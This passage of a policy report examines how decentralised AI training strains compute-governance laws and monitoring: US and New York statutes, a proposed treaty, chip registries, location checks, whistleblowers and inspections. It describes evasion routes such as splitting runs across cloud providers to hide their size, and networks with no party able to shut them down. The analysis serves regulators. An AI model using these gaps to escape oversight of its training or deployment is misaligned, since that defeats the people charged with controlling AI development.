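New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as published by the New York State Senate, now has nearly the same structure, with 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The earlier text from the New York State Senate also covered models made by distillation, which is training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, in this case a frontier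 model. The amended definition no longer mentions distillation. This matters for decentralised projects because distillation can add capabilities that they lack the resources to develop from scratch.

The revenue tests leave a much larger gap than decentralised training does. A volunteer network has little or no revenue, so it would face only the lighter duties even for a run above 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers. A start-up with rich investors and no customers would be in the same position, and it could train its model openly in a data centre.

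Congress is considering a national version. In July 2026 a bipartisan group of representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives. LegiScan's *US HB9925*, a legislative tracking page, listed it as pending in committee. The bill uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and has two higher tiers:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years |
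|---|---|---|
| Large developer | more than $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large developer | more than $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

Under the bill, the regulator could raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. This is a weakness if decentralised training grows. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same compute, so networks could produce more dangerous models without larger training runs, and the regulator would have no power to bring them under the law. California's law is more flexible. Its legislature noted that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and might then need further legislation. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

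### Rules that count machines

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report any cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second if its machines were in a single data centre and had network links faster than 100 Gbit/s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

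At the H100's rated 16-bit speed, 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 100,000 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach the order's model threshold in a month:

10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The cluster test therefore covered sites that could train a reportable model in about a month, whether or not anyone had done so. This gives a regulator earlier notice than a test based on the model. It is also easier to check, because the regulator can see a building but not the total number of operations.

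However, the test covers only concentrated hardware. The network behind Pluralis-8B does not meet any part of the definition, since its machines were in many places, had ordinary internet connections, and together had about 1/2,500 of the required speed. A much larger network of this kind would still fall outside it. A bill in the previous US Congress had the same limitation because it defined a covered data centre as "physically co-located machines" with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations.

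Such a test would still cover multi-site training by a large company. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, the 23 sites average about 160,000 chips each, and every site would have to be reported separately.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes much lower limits. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of AI that would far exceed human abilities. Under the proposed treaty, led by the United States and China, countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $400,000 to $500,000. A single cluster at that limit would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation.

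These limits would affect current decentralised training. INTELLECT-1, Consilience, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are all in the monitored range, and Covenant-72B used nearly half the compute at which the ban begins. The proposal also treats chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, even when they are far apart. The Pluralis-8B network, with the rated speed of 40 H100s, would therefore qualify, although a single RTX 5090 is only about a fifth as fast as an H100.

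This wording closes the legal gap in the American cluster tests, but it makes enforcement much harder, because inspectors would have to know which of the world's gaming cards were working together. A 2026 simulation by MIRI suggests that training runs could exceed compute thresholds without large sites, though they would cost more.

### Splitting runs and spreading capabilities

Kryś and colleagues describe three ways that training across many locations could weaken oversight. Developers could more easily split up a run to hide its size, more groups could gain advanced capabilities, and authorities could have no way to shut a system down.

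A developer who wanted to avoid attention could split one training run among several cloud companies, so that each saw only a moderately sized customer. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". It would not change the developer's legal duties, since the threshold applies to the finished model, but no single cloud company would know that the threshold had been passed. Kryś and colleagues think low-communication algorithms make this considerably more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

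This threat is more realistic than a secret run on gaming cards. The developer could use ordinary rented data-centre chips, which cost about half as much as consumer cards for an equally good model. It also involves a small number of cloud companies, which a regulator can require to share information.

The spread of capabilities is harder to judge. Kryś and colleagues expect more people to gain access to powerful models and to own them, partly because reinforcement learning and other later stages of training suit scattered machines. They think decentralised training would matter most if the companies that now publish their models' weights stopped doing so. Until then, it adds little, because anyone can already download better models than Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised training by the risk it adds to what is already available, and accept that governments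 may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier.

They also see benefits. Collectively owned models could reduce the power of a few large companies, and people might allow training on private data, such as car telemetry, if the data never left their machines.

### Who answers for a model that nobody holds

Every run so far has had an identifiable organiser. For joint projects, the Commission's guidelines treat either the coordinator or the consortium as the provider, depending on the facts and the contracts. Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1, and Pluralis ran Pluralis-8B and held the complete model, so each company would be the obvious provider of its model. The provider of Covenant-72B is slightly harder to identify, because about 20 participants at a time had full copies and any of them could have offered the model to users. But Covenant AI launched the run, so it would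 count as having "initiated the training" under the American definitions.

Under Pluralis's plan for shared ownership, no participant would possess the whole model. At least four parties might then be responsible:

- **The company that wrote the software.** It may have started the run, but it might no longer control it, as with Covenant AI's projects after the company left Bittensor.
- **Whoever runs the admission or coordination service.** This is the most practical choice while such a service exists. The newest version of Pluralis's software relies on one more than the previous version did.
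- **The contributors as a group.** New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which seems to fit a volunteer network well. The FRONTIER Act refers to an "entity" and does not define the word.
- **Whoever sells access to the model.** European law makes putting a model on the market central to being a provider, so a company that offered the network's model to European customers would be an obvious target.

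New York's wording is the most useful for a regulator, but the FRONTIER Act could soon override it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, the bill would prevent states from imposing their own duties in this area and is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. If Congress passed the bill in this form, it would be wise to define "entity" broadly enough to include informal groups.

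A training run spread across the world could still fall under New York's law, which applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. On a literal reading, one contributor with a graphics card in Brooklyn could be enough.

A party that is legally responsible for a model may still be unable to carry out its duties. A provider has to predict when the model will cross a threshold, describe its training data and report incidents within a few days. In an open network, the number of machines may change from week to week, the organisers may not see which text each participant used, and there may be nobody monitoring how customers use the model. The responsible party could also be a group whose members know one another only by their cryptocurrency addresses.

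### Stopping a run that has no owner

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a frontier developer to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Because these orders apply only to frontier developers, they could not be used against a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The bill also makes them the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, still considers the FRONTIER Act much stronger than the alternative that Anthropic circulated in Congress.

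Such an order would be effective against today's decentralised runs if they were large enough to fall under the law. Pluralis-8B would have stopped as soon as Pluralis switched off its own machines, and Covenant-72B depended on one validator and on Cloudflare's storage. Kryś and colleagues worry about the true peer-to-peer network that some developers are working towards, in which the machines would coordinate among themselves, check one another's work and replace any that leave.

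Stopping the use of a finished model is a separate problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no order can recall every copy. Kryś and colleagues argue that this is less serious than it sounds as long as running a large model for many users requires data-centre hardware, because an authority can approach the hardware's owner. Several groups are working on peer-to-peer inference, which would weaken that control too.

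A model split among its contributors might be easier to stop than a published one. To stop a published model, an authority would have to find every copy. A split model needs at least one working machine for each stage of its pipeline, so the authority could disable it by reaching everyone who holds a particular stage. This works only if no participant has quietly collected all the stages and the authority can identify the holders, who may live in many countries.

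### Who could train a model outside the rules

The practical risk depends on who would want to use scattered hardware and what else they could do with the same money.

**A small criminal group** has little reason to train a large model, because adapting an existing one is far easier. Renting H100s for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $30 million, and consumer cards would cost roughly twice as much. Hijacked home computers would be free, but few have the memory and fast connection that Pluralis-8B required, and their owners might notice a graphics card running at full power for months. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $10 million at the same rental prices, and then published the weights. Fine-tuning such a model takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. In the EU, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification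 uses more than a third of the original training compute, so the rules for model developers would rarely apply to such a group.

**A company** could afford a run above the European threshold, and a well-funded one could pay the roughly $300 million that 10²⁶ FLOP would cost. But it would have little reason to spread the work among households, because data-centre chips are cheaper for the same result. The run would also be hard to keep secret, because staff might talk, investors ask questions, and customers would have to know that the model exists. A company that wanted to hide a run would be more likely to split it among cloud providers or keep the finished model for internal use. Many start-ups would not need to hide anything, because their revenue would be too low for the stricter American duties to apply.

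**A state** has the best combination of money, expertise and motive for evading the rules. American and European laws can't compel a foreign government to disclose its own programmes, so evasion by a state matters mainly under a treaty. A government that wanted to cheat on a treaty it had signed could pay for an inefficient training run, keep its staff quiet and take over machines in its own territory. But data-centre chips in inconspicuous buildings would probably suit it better than gaming cards, which cost more and use more power for the same work. Export controls limit this option by restricting how many advanced chips a state can get. The danger is greatest for agreements with low compute limits, since a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs only a few million dollars.

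**An open volunteer network** is the actor least able to hide. It has to advertise for contributors, publish its software and explain how to join, and most projects so far have reported their progress in public. It is also limited by its size. The Pluralis-8B network would take about 36 years to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although a popular cause or a valuable cryptocurrency could attract many more machines. Even then, a regulator would probably know about the run well before it reached the threshold, but would have difficulty deciding whom to hold responsible and how to stop it.

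### How much regulators should worry

Several researchers think that governments have little reason to worry for now. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing power, argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre compute to train frontier models, even across several locations. A government could keep track of so few companies, and they would struggle to build the sites and the cables between them in secret. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, says in the same article that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible.

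Their argument is convincing for multi-site training by large companies, but less complete for decentralised networks, which use existing internet connections and have many owners. A network made up partly of gaming cards has since trained a small model, Pluralis-8B, but nothing in 2026 has brought such a network close to the frontier. Transformer's main caveat is reinforcement learning, which needs much less communication and makes up a growing share of training. Erdil warns that researchers don't yet understand its effects well.

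Epoch AI also doubts that decentralised projects will reach the frontier this decade, but points out that they limit which models a government can regulate by watching large data centres. Any model small enough for a decentralised network could be trained without a large data centre, so rules that depend on finding such data centres work reliably only for larger models. The largest decentralised run so far used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The American threshold is about 200 times higher and the European one about 20 times higher, so both have a comfortable margin. The proposed treaty's ban begins at only twice the compute of that run, and volunteers can already train models in the range the treaty would monitor.

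If decentralised runs returned to their earlier growth of 20 times a year, they would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a year and 10²⁶ in less than two.

Mueller (2025), a scholar of internet governance, rejects the whole approach in *It's just distributed computing*. He argues that AI is one use of a worldwide system of computers, networks, software and data, not a separate technology that a government can isolate, and that controlling it would mean controlling all four. He would rather regulate particular uses of machine learning, such as in medicine or finance, where the harms are specific and existing authorities have experience.

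This objection is strongest against rules that would reach ordinary hardware. Enforcing a treaty that covers any 16 H100-equivalents working together would require knowing a lot about what private computers are doing. The objection is weaker against SB 53 or the EU's higher threshold, which place duties on a few companies and leave everyone else's computers alone. Regulating how models are used also does little about people who already intend to break the law, whose access to the model is the problem.

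Pluralis argues that decentralised training would make AI safer, contrary to the view of most regulators. Long (2024), the company's founder, writes in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that today's system concentrates dangerous technology in a few secretive companies. Long argues that in an open network, outsiders could see what was being trained, many people would share in decisions about it, and access would not depend on one company's interests. The transparency argument has some support, since Pluralis published live data on its training run, while frontier developers rarely disclose even the size of theirs. The argument about shared decisions has less support, because Pluralis chose the model, the training text and the participants.

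Long also recognises that no single party could halt a collectively trained model, a problem the paper's title refers to. Participants would have to stop it through shared governance, which would require them to agree quickly that the model was dangerous, even if they were earning money from it. Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor after a dispute over control suggests how hard such agreement can be.

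## Which forms of monitoring would still work

If developers could train models without large buildings, an authority would need other evidence of a training run, such as records of chips, cloud rentals and payments, or information from the people involved. Only some of this evidence would remain available and reliable if the run used hardware from many owners.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier must confirm that developers used their declared chips as they said, and that the resulting models follow the rules. It must also confirm that declared data centres did no extra work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Decentralised training mainly makes the last of these harder to confirm.

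Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle do the whole job, so a regime that combined them would have several backups:

1. Security features inside AI chips keep a record of what each chip has run.
2. Network taps sample the data that chips send one another.
3. Sensors measure power use and other physical signs, to check that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.
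4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. National intelligence agencies look for violations themselves.

The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, though nobody knows how reliable they would be. The three technical layers still need research. A verifier might need one tap or sensor per chip, or millions in total, but could use one per rack if it accepted larger errors.

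In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware measures from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and finds that the measures a treaty would need most are the least mature. The table uses Ansari's ratings for the hardware measures. The last three columns show how much a regulator could learn from each measure under different arrangements.

| Measure | Readiness | One company, several large sites | Many owners of data-centre chips | Home computers |
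|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observing large sites | usable now | strong | weak | none |
| Cloud customer checks | near-term | strong | weak | none |
| Chip registry | near-term | strong | strong | not covered |
| Location checks | near-term | strong | strong | not covered |
| Licensing and metering in chips | needs research | strong | strong | not covered |
| Networking limits in chips | speculative | moderate | weak | none |
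| Whistleblower programmes | usable now | strong | moderate | moderate |
| Financial records | usable now | strong | moderate | weak |
| Inspections | usable now | strong | moderate | impractical |

### Large sites and their electricity

A regulator can find a large data centre from its permits, its grid connection, and satellite or infrared images. Electricity meters show how heavily the site is being used. Authorities and utilities already collect much of this information for other reasons, so the main public cost would be staff to analyse it. The United States no longer has a general federal duty to report large clusters, which ended when Executive Order 14110 was revoked.

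Power use is only a rough sign of AI training. It can't distinguish training from, say, climate simulation, and Ansari notes that no published study gives a false-alarm rate.

Monitoring based on power draw would still work well if training were split across several large sites. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, the 23 sites would draw more than 400 megawatts each on average. This monitoring fails for much smaller sites. The 160 or so chips used to train Covenant-72B could draw at most about 190 kilowatts, or less than 10 kilowatts per participant. A home computer with an RTX 5090 draws about half as much as an average household.

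### Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how many and for how long, because they need this for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable now, and rates full identity checks, including checks on who really owns a customer company, as feasible in the near term. Providers would pay most of the cost and probably pass it on to customers.

Under one proposal that Ansari describes, compute providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold. They would not need to see the customer's data or code. Reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, so a customer approaching it would be easy to notice. If a developer rents from several providers, the regulator has to combine their totals, which is harder than the checks themselves.

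Decentralised training weakens the signal much more. When contributors rent their own machines, providers have many small customers with no obvious connection. Software can recognise AI training from power and network data, and was 95 per cent accurate in one set of tests across ten model designs. But its accuracy falls when a run spans several providers.

The United States may soon introduce a related control, a licence requirement for remote access to AI chips. A defence bill that House leaders released on 8 December would oblige the Commerce Department to introduce it, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

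### Chip registries and export records

A registry would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners from the factory to its destruction. Fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023, so new chips would be fairly easy to register. Chips already in use would be harder to register because officials would have to trace them through earlier sales. Ansari rates a registry as near-term, while customs records can already be used to trace exports.

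Officials could check a registry by random sampling, which keeps the public cost down when the aim is to detect large diversions. Suppose that 1 per cent of registered chips are missing. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips would all be in the right place is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

so 300 checks would reveal the problem 95 per cent of the time. One per cent of Epoch AI's worldwide estimate of 15.7 million H100-equivalents is 157,000, enough for a very large run.

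Small diversions take far more checks to find. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would apply to clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. To have the same 95 per cent chance of noticing that 16 chips were missing from 15.7 million, officials would have to check about 2.7 million chips. A registry therefore suits a rule about the frontier much better than a rule about small clusters.

A registry still lists chips that are spread across many sites, which is its main advantage over watching buildings. Baker and colleagues expect chip tracking to remain effective even if developers divide training among relatively small clusters. But a registry records who owns each chip without showing how it is used. If 20 registered owners lent their servers to one training run, the regulator would need other evidence to connect them.

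### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a coded message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. For a reply that takes 10 milliseconds:

300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

A chip that answers a server in Singapore quickly enough cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. Timing its answers to several servers narrows the area further.

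Ansari cites a study by Brass and Aarne, who consider such checks feasible in the near future using only software. They estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about as much as the chips in four or five eight-H100 servers. This is one of the few published cost estimates for any of these measures.

The US Congress is close to requiring tracking for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent chip smuggling to China. According to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), the tracking could consist of inspections, company attestations or location signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce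 Department up to a year to introduce the requirement and would cover only chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country.

By 8 December the act was part of the annual defence bill (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote on the bill that week. The act was not yet law, but its prospects were good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The chip-tracking provisions in the final text may differ from the March version.

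The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not commented. Nvidia already sells a related tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026).

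China's government objects to the wider package of chip controls, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Decentralised training does not weaken location checks, because each check concerns a single chip. But the checks are designed to detect smuggling, and a decentralised run may not involve any. Every server that took part in INTELLECT-1 could have been where its owner said it was. Location data would help a regulator find the owners of chips, but it would not show that the chips were working together.

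### Licensing and networking limits built into chips

Chips could also count their own operations, or work at full speed only while they have a valid licence. In one design, a chip whose licence expires falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. An operation counter would be especially useful against decentralised training, because it measures the quantity used in the law. A regulator could add up totals from chips anywhere in the world if it knew which chips belonged to the same run.

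None of this is ready. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, not for use as evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that developing secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years, and getting enough of them into use another 4 years. By that estimate, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if work began now.

The cost could also be very high. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current chips are reliable enough for an agreement between rival states, and hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Companies would pay most of this unless governments compensated them.

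The political objection may be more serious than the technical one. Whoever controls the licences could switch off another country's computers, and many governments would not accept that risk. One response is to require several governments to approve any shutdown. Another is to let the authority see which licences a country issues without the power to refuse them.

Limits on networking look much less promising. One proposal would restrict chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second (8 Gbit/s) when communicating with chips outside an approved group. This would seriously hinder conventional training across a large cluster, but it would not have affected INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B, which were designed for slower links. Ansari rates the idea as speculative and cites earlier researchers who doubt its long-term value for the same reason.

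### Whistleblowers and other human sources

Training a frontier model takes many people, and any of them might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres. A formal programme could offer anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular meetings between staff and inspectors. It would need no new technology, so it would be cheap and quick to set up.

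Legal protection for AI whistleblowers is still weak in the United States. In August 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) was still urging Congress to expand its proposals. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not illegal. The article gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who risked nearly $2 million in company shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

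Spreading a company's training across several sites does not reduce the number of people who know about it, and might increase that number. Baker and colleagues argue that human sources could remain effective even against a network of thousands of consumer devices, because so many people would be involved. This argument is only partly convincing, because a contributor who holds one stage of a model may know little about what the whole model can do or how its organisers plan to use it. The organisers have the useful information, and there may be only a few of them. Whistleblower protections for employees may also not cover volunteers.

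On the other hand, a regulator doesn't need a whistleblower to learn about a run that advertises for participants.

Interviews have similar strengths but depend on the organisation's cooperation. Intelligence agencies can work without it, and governments already pay for them. Their findings are harder for other countries to check, which limits their use in a treaty.

### Financial records

Large training runs are expensive wherever the chips are. Renting enough H100s for 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would cost about $30 million. Auditors could compare a company's spending on chips, cloud services and electricity with the training it has declared. The spending records already exist, so the public would pay mainly for the auditors. Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as a supplement to their six layers, because documents alone can't prove what a company did with its chips.

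Spending is a much weaker signal when volunteers supply the hardware. Most of the cost would be electricity, divided among thousands of household bills, and the organiser's accounts might show only spending on coordination.

Networks that pay participants in cryptocurrency are easier to monitor in one respect, because a public blockchain records every payment. An investigator could see whether a network was growing and how it divided rewards. Linking the payments to people would usually require help from the exchanges where participants convert their earnings into ordinary money.

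### Inspections

Inspectors can visit a data centre today, count its chips and compare them with a declaration. Ansari finds no technological obstacle. Staff time limits inspections, and a visit shows only what is there that day. Short-notice visits provide better evidence than scheduled ones. Rehman, who has no legal training, criticises the March version of the Chip Security Act for mentioning only "periodic" audits, which doesn't require surprise visits.

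Inspectors also have to know where to go. This is a small problem when one company trains across several sites. In a decentralised run, the number of visits grows with the number of owners, and inspectors learn less from each visit. They would have learned less from visiting all 176 outside operators in Pluralis-8B than from one visit to Pluralis, whose own machines did most of the training.

Inspections are therefore most useful for following up a specific lead from a registry, a cloud company or an informant.

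### Gaming cards

Few of these measures cover gaming cards. Millions of these cards are in private hands, and people buy them for games, video editing and design. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that would occupy thousands of high-end AI chips for months, partly because a lower limit would intrude on consumer hardware. The Chip Security Act's March text would not apply to a card that stays in an American home.

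Registering gaming cards would take a lot of effort and cover little computing power. Matching the rated speed of one of the largest data centres of 2025 would require 1.4 million RTX 5090s, and most owners would have only one. A register of a million of these cards would cover about 212,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.4 per cent of Epoch AI's worldwide total. Very few of those cards would ever take part in a training run.

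Registration wouldn't show what the cards were doing either. To learn that, an authority would need information about activity on private computers, and even a good detection program would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 cards out of a million were training a model, and a program judged each card correctly 95 per cent of the time:

- correct alarms: 95% × 1,000 = 950
- false alarms: 5% × 999,000 ≈ 50,000

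About 98 per cent of the alarms would be false. The 95 per cent accuracy figure comes from tests in cooperative data centres, and accuracy in homes would probably be lower because many people legitimately run AI models on their own graphics cards. Investigating 50,000 innocent people would be expensive and would quickly turn the public against the programme. Location checks would also intrude on privacy by recording where people live.

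Whether monitoring should cover gaming cards depends on how low the legal limit is. Salad, the commercial network of gaming cards, could at best do less than 1 per cent of the work that Microsoft's Fairwater site could do in the same time, so a regulator concerned with the frontier can ignore it. But over 100 days Salad could still exceed the European threshold, and far exceed the level at which the proposed treaty's ban begins. A government that wanted to enforce such a low limit could not leave out consumer hardware altogether.

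Monitoring could still leave out individual households. A legal duty to declare a large run could apply to its organiser, whatever cards the participants used. Sellers could report very large purchases, even if small buyers were generally exempt. A register of data-centre chips would cover some participants, such as those who joined Pluralis-8B with an L40S, without including gaming cards.

### From watching sites to tracking chips, people, money and use

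Monitoring large sites is a fairly unintrusive way to regulate AI, because it affects few companies and officials can do much of it from outside. If training became hard to detect, regulators would have to combine several weaker sources of information, most of which intrude more on private business. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that chip registries, whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make it possible to monitor distributed training again.

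Opponents of chip tracking can point out that it would burden many legitimate businesses and might be used to control them. An authority could reduce the burden by tracking only data-centre chips and exempting small owners. It could also keep tracking separate from any power to switch chips off. Baker and colleagues note that ownership records are much less sensitive than model weights or training code, so companies would have less to fear from a leak.

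Another objection is that tracking will become less useful over time, because each year a developer needs fewer chips to reach the same capability. Ansari adds that registries are practical partly because so few factories make advanced chips, and that this may not last. Both points are good reasons to start a registry soon, to review its limits often, and not to expect it to keep any fixed level of capability out of reach forever.

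Relying on insiders and financial records raises concerns about informers, trade secrets and financial surveillance. Narrow rules can help. For example, inspectors could ask staff only about an agreed list of possible violations, and auditors could look only at spending large enough to pay for a run above the legal threshold. Either kind of evidence could justify an inspection without proving a violation. Relying on insiders alone would be unwise, because Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people needed to develop a model, although managers and data-centre staff would probably remain.

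The largest change would be to regulate the release and use of models more heavily, regardless of who trained them or where. A company that offered a powerful model to the public might have to test it for dangerous abilities, block some requests and report serious incidents. This would help when training is hard to detect, because a model with many users can't be secret. It would also suit Mueller and other critics of compute rules.

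Such duties come late, however. Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public products would miss a dangerous model that a developer uses internally and never releases. Heavy internal use still takes a lot of computing power, so chip registries and cloud records could provide some warning. Models with published weights are harder to deal with. Authorities could place duties on companies that host such a model for many users, but this would not affect someone who runs a copy privately.

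Neither site monitoring nor its replacements offer much protection against private copies. Baker and colleagues accept that rules can't indefinitely stop people from developing a given capability. They see verification as a way to ensure that governments understand the newest capabilities and can prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Even if decentralised networks remain years behind the frontier, they limit how long governments have to prepare.
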